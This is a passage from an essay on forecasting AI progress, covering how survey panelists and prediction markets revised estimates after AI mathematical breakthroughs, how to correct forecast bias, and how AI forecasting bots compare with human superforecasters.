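But this depends heavily on the assumed spread. If results typically miss by a full doubling instead of half a doubling, eight hours is only twice as likely at the fast rate, and the fast rate's weight rises to 67%. Forecasters whose ranges are too narrow will therefore overreact when they are wrong. They can guard against this by basing the spread on how far earlier forecasts missed.

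### How people revised their views in practice

LEAP asked the same question in its first and eighth waves, about nine months apart. Panelists gave the chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each level of a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

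| Group | Wave 1 average | Wave 8 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts most and closed about half their gap with the experts, while the public fell further behind. About 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The average rose even though a good many people came to expect less from AI.

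It is hard to tell whether these changes were large enough, because the question is about impact, which depends on how people use AI, and the second survey closed in May, before AI had solved any Millennium Prize Problem. One test is whether upward and downward revisions balance over a long series of questions. They should, because a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it today. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly. One change between two waves is not enough to apply this test.

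The Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks worse by this standard. It moved earlier after July, but in November the predicted date was still nine years away. A median is very sensitive to people who never return to update their answers, the problem Mowshowitz pointed out. If 60 of 100 forecasters gave dates after 2040 in July and then forgot about the question, the median stays after 2040 however early the other 40 think the proof will come.

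The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast quickly. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Besides the surprise in mathematics, the change rests on Patel's view that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, in which persistence and wide knowledge produce ideas that tests can then confirm. Developers care whether a method trains better models and don't need a deep theory of it. Patel also cites evidence that AI has begun to do this research. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. After three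 months inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. This is a fair reply about mathematics, but it assumes that AI research doesn't need that ability either. If the bottleneck is deciding which large experiments deserve months of computing time, fast progress on well-scoped tasks will help less than Patel expects. Still, Patel has a reason for linking the surprise to the new date, which is better than making every forecast date earlier because one milestone came early.

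Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, watched the same events and still expects a longer wait. In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether AI that improves itself could speed up progress enormously without more computing power or new data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident in such a feedback loop, because it would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before stopping. According to Patel, Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

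Erdil's forecast in effect combines a fairly small chance of an explosion soon with a larger chance of slower growth. A headline giving only the year 2040 would leave out the chance of an explosion soon, which matters most for the next three years. The gap with Kokotajlo is also smaller than it sounds. Moving from 20% to 50% takes evidence that is four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. One good year of data could provide that.

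Both made checkable forecasts for 2027. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### The jump on P versus NP

In response to the Riemann proof, traders raised the chance of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 from about 5% to over 50%, or from odds of about 1:19 to better than even. A change that large is justified only if the Riemann proof was at least about 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved by then as in a world where it isn't.

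Moving from 5% to 50% seems too much. AI could easily be strong enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 while P versus NP remains unsolved until 2030 or later, since nobody knows how much harder it is. Suppose a trader had thought the Riemann proof had a 30% chance of appearing even if P versus NP would not be solved soon. The proof could then be at most 3.3 times as likely if P versus NP would be solved soon, because no probability exceeds 100%, so the trader's 5% should rise to no more than 15%. To reach 50%, the trader must have thought the proof had at most about a 5% chance if P versus NP would not be solved soon. A trader could also decide, as Mowshowitz did, that the old 5% had been too low, but that alone would not justify 50%.

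Prices for different dates were also hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz reports that the market gave a 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days. If the chance stayed that high in every later 37-day period, it would reach about 85% by the end of 2027, far above the price for that date. Traders may have suspected that a company already had a proof and would soon announce it, which would explain a high chance at first and a lower one later. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. Prices for distant dates may be lower because traders have to tie up money until a market settles.

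EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) reported on November 27 that P versus NP remained unresolved. Neither a quick solution nor a long wait would prove whether the traders were right to change their forecast so much, because they gave both outcomes close to an even chance.

### Why a fixed correction fails

After several misses in the same direction, it is tempting to adjust every forecast by the same amount, for example by doubling each predicted time horizon or moving each date nine years earlier. This treats the average past error as a permanent bias. Some of it is bad luck that won't repeat, and a forecaster can estimate how much:

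bias estimate = average miss × B² / (B² + E²/n)

B is the size of the lasting bias the forecaster thinks plausible, E is the typical error on one question, and n is the number of independent misses. As a made-up example of how much n matters, suppose forecasts were too low by one doubling on average, E is also one doubling, and B is half a doubling.

| Evidence | Estimated bias | Correction to the next forecast |
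|---|---|---|
| One miss | 0.20 doublings | 15% higher |
| Four closely related misses, counted as 1.86 | 0.32 doublings | 25% higher |
| Four independent misses | 0.50 doublings | 41% higher |
| Naive correction | 1 doubling | 100% higher |

Four famous theorems proved by the same few models are closer to the second row than the third. Treating them as four separate pieces of evidence would make the correction much too large, and the naive correction is even larger.

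A correction that is right on average would still not suit every question. If forecasters underestimate the growth rate, a multiplier that works for a one-year forecast is too small for a three-year one. AI Digest's respondents underestimated hacking test scores and company revenue but overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores in the same year. Raising all their forecasts would have improved some but made others less accurate.

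Forecasters may also have already corrected for underestimation. If a panel shortens its assumed doubling time from seven months to four after underestimating a year's progress, its next forecasts include the faster pace. A reader who then doubles those forecasts corrects for the same error twice. It is better to find the assumption that failed, such as an old starting figure or an outdated growth rate, and replace it.

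### AI systems as forecasters

AI itself might offer a way round human bias, since it can read far more news than a person and revise a forecast every day. On short-term questions it has nearly caught up with the best people. Wilson gives the score of the ten-bot team against Metaculus's professionals in each tournament, with zero meaning that the two did equally well:

| Tournament | Bots' score per question |
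|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were better than the bots (p = 0.935), but it does not show that the two groups were equal. For the spring, *FutureEval Spring Results* gave a 95% interval from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

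In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued that people and AI were statistically tied, based on the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. An AI from the company Preseen had come third in the latest one. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks the best language models are close to the best forecasters on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, so has some interest in the conclusion, but AI held five of the top ten places in the summer contest at the time.

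The main dispute concerns ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI with superforecasters. Its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, or from prediction markets. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

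LEAP's panelists had not expected AI to match the superforecasters' score so soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives their median dates for AI beating that score as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The question may still be open, since matching the score doesn't count as beating it, but AI got close within about five months of the survey's publication in February. However, some of the superforecasters who gave early dates said that a win would mean little. One pointed out that if enough AI systems were tested, one would eventually beat the score by chance.

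Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim that AI matches superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them. The comparison now relies on a statistical adjustment to put old human scores and new AI scores on one scale. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn.

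Good Judgment's other main objection, and the stronger one, is that AI may be copying. On market questions, the AI can see the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* tested this by comparing each entrant with a program that just repeats the price it sees. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the copier and none demonstrably beat it. Matching a market can be useful, but an AI that follows the price will miss whatever the traders miss, including the pace of AI progress. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 and markets swung towards expecting no more rises in US interest rates. The superforecasters were right. That steadiness is valuable after dramatic news, but it can look exactly like failing to update on news that matters.

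None of these contests shows that AI is good at forecasting AI. Claude gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance within 40 days and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. If the chance stayed at 0.05% every 40 days, an even chance of a proof would take about 150 years. On the same assumption, the Metaculus median of 2035 corresponds to roughly 0.8% every 40 days. That median was itself much too late, and Claude was far more confident than the crowd that no proof was near. The crowd's implied chance for those 40 days would be lower than 0.8% if it expected AI to improve over the decade, but 0.05% still needed a good argument.

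When someone told Claude the result, the biggest error it listed was ignoring a subtle clue in the question. People rarely ask about a proof in the next 40 days without a reason, and somebody might already have found one. A suspicious forecaster could easily make too much of this clue. A simpler lesson is to ask an AI for its latest evidence and when that evidence dates from. An AI's training data end months before anyone uses it, so unless it searches for recent results, it may start from a badly outdated picture of AI.

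### What survey designers and readers can do

Survey designers can date every starting figure and update it when a new result arrives. The record LEAP gave as its starting figure doubled while people were still answering. The organisers could have let those who had already replied revise their forecasts, or shown the new figure to a random half of those who had not. The random split would also have measured how much an old figure lowers forecasts.

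For the time horizon question, designers could ask for the probability of more than eight hours as well as a median, since that probability would reflect a possible acceleration. They could also show respondents what their answers imply. If a member of the public predicts a horizon of 3 hours in 2026 and says it will reach eight hours in 2037, they could see a note that the second answer requires progress to slow sharply, and then keep or change it.

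Asking the same people repeatedly helps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, which is long enough to check whether forecasters keep revising their estimates in the same direction. Platforms that leave questions open for years could show when each person last updated their forecast and publish a separate median for recent forecasts.

The most useful habit for readers, which takes no training, is to look up the current figure before judging a forecast. Someone who read in June that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year could have found that the record was already 3.1. If progress were slow enough to reach only 3.4 by then, the next doubling would take nearly five years. The forecast most likely started from an old figure, and the reader could have made a better one by doubling 3.1 once, to about 6 hours, and allowing for as much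 as 12.

When a forecast gives only a year, readers can look for the probability that the event happens much sooner. They can also check what would count as fulfilling the forecast, because a working proof and an official prize may arrive years apart. When several startling results appear together, readers can ask whether they came from the same model before treating each one as a separate reason to revise every forecast date.
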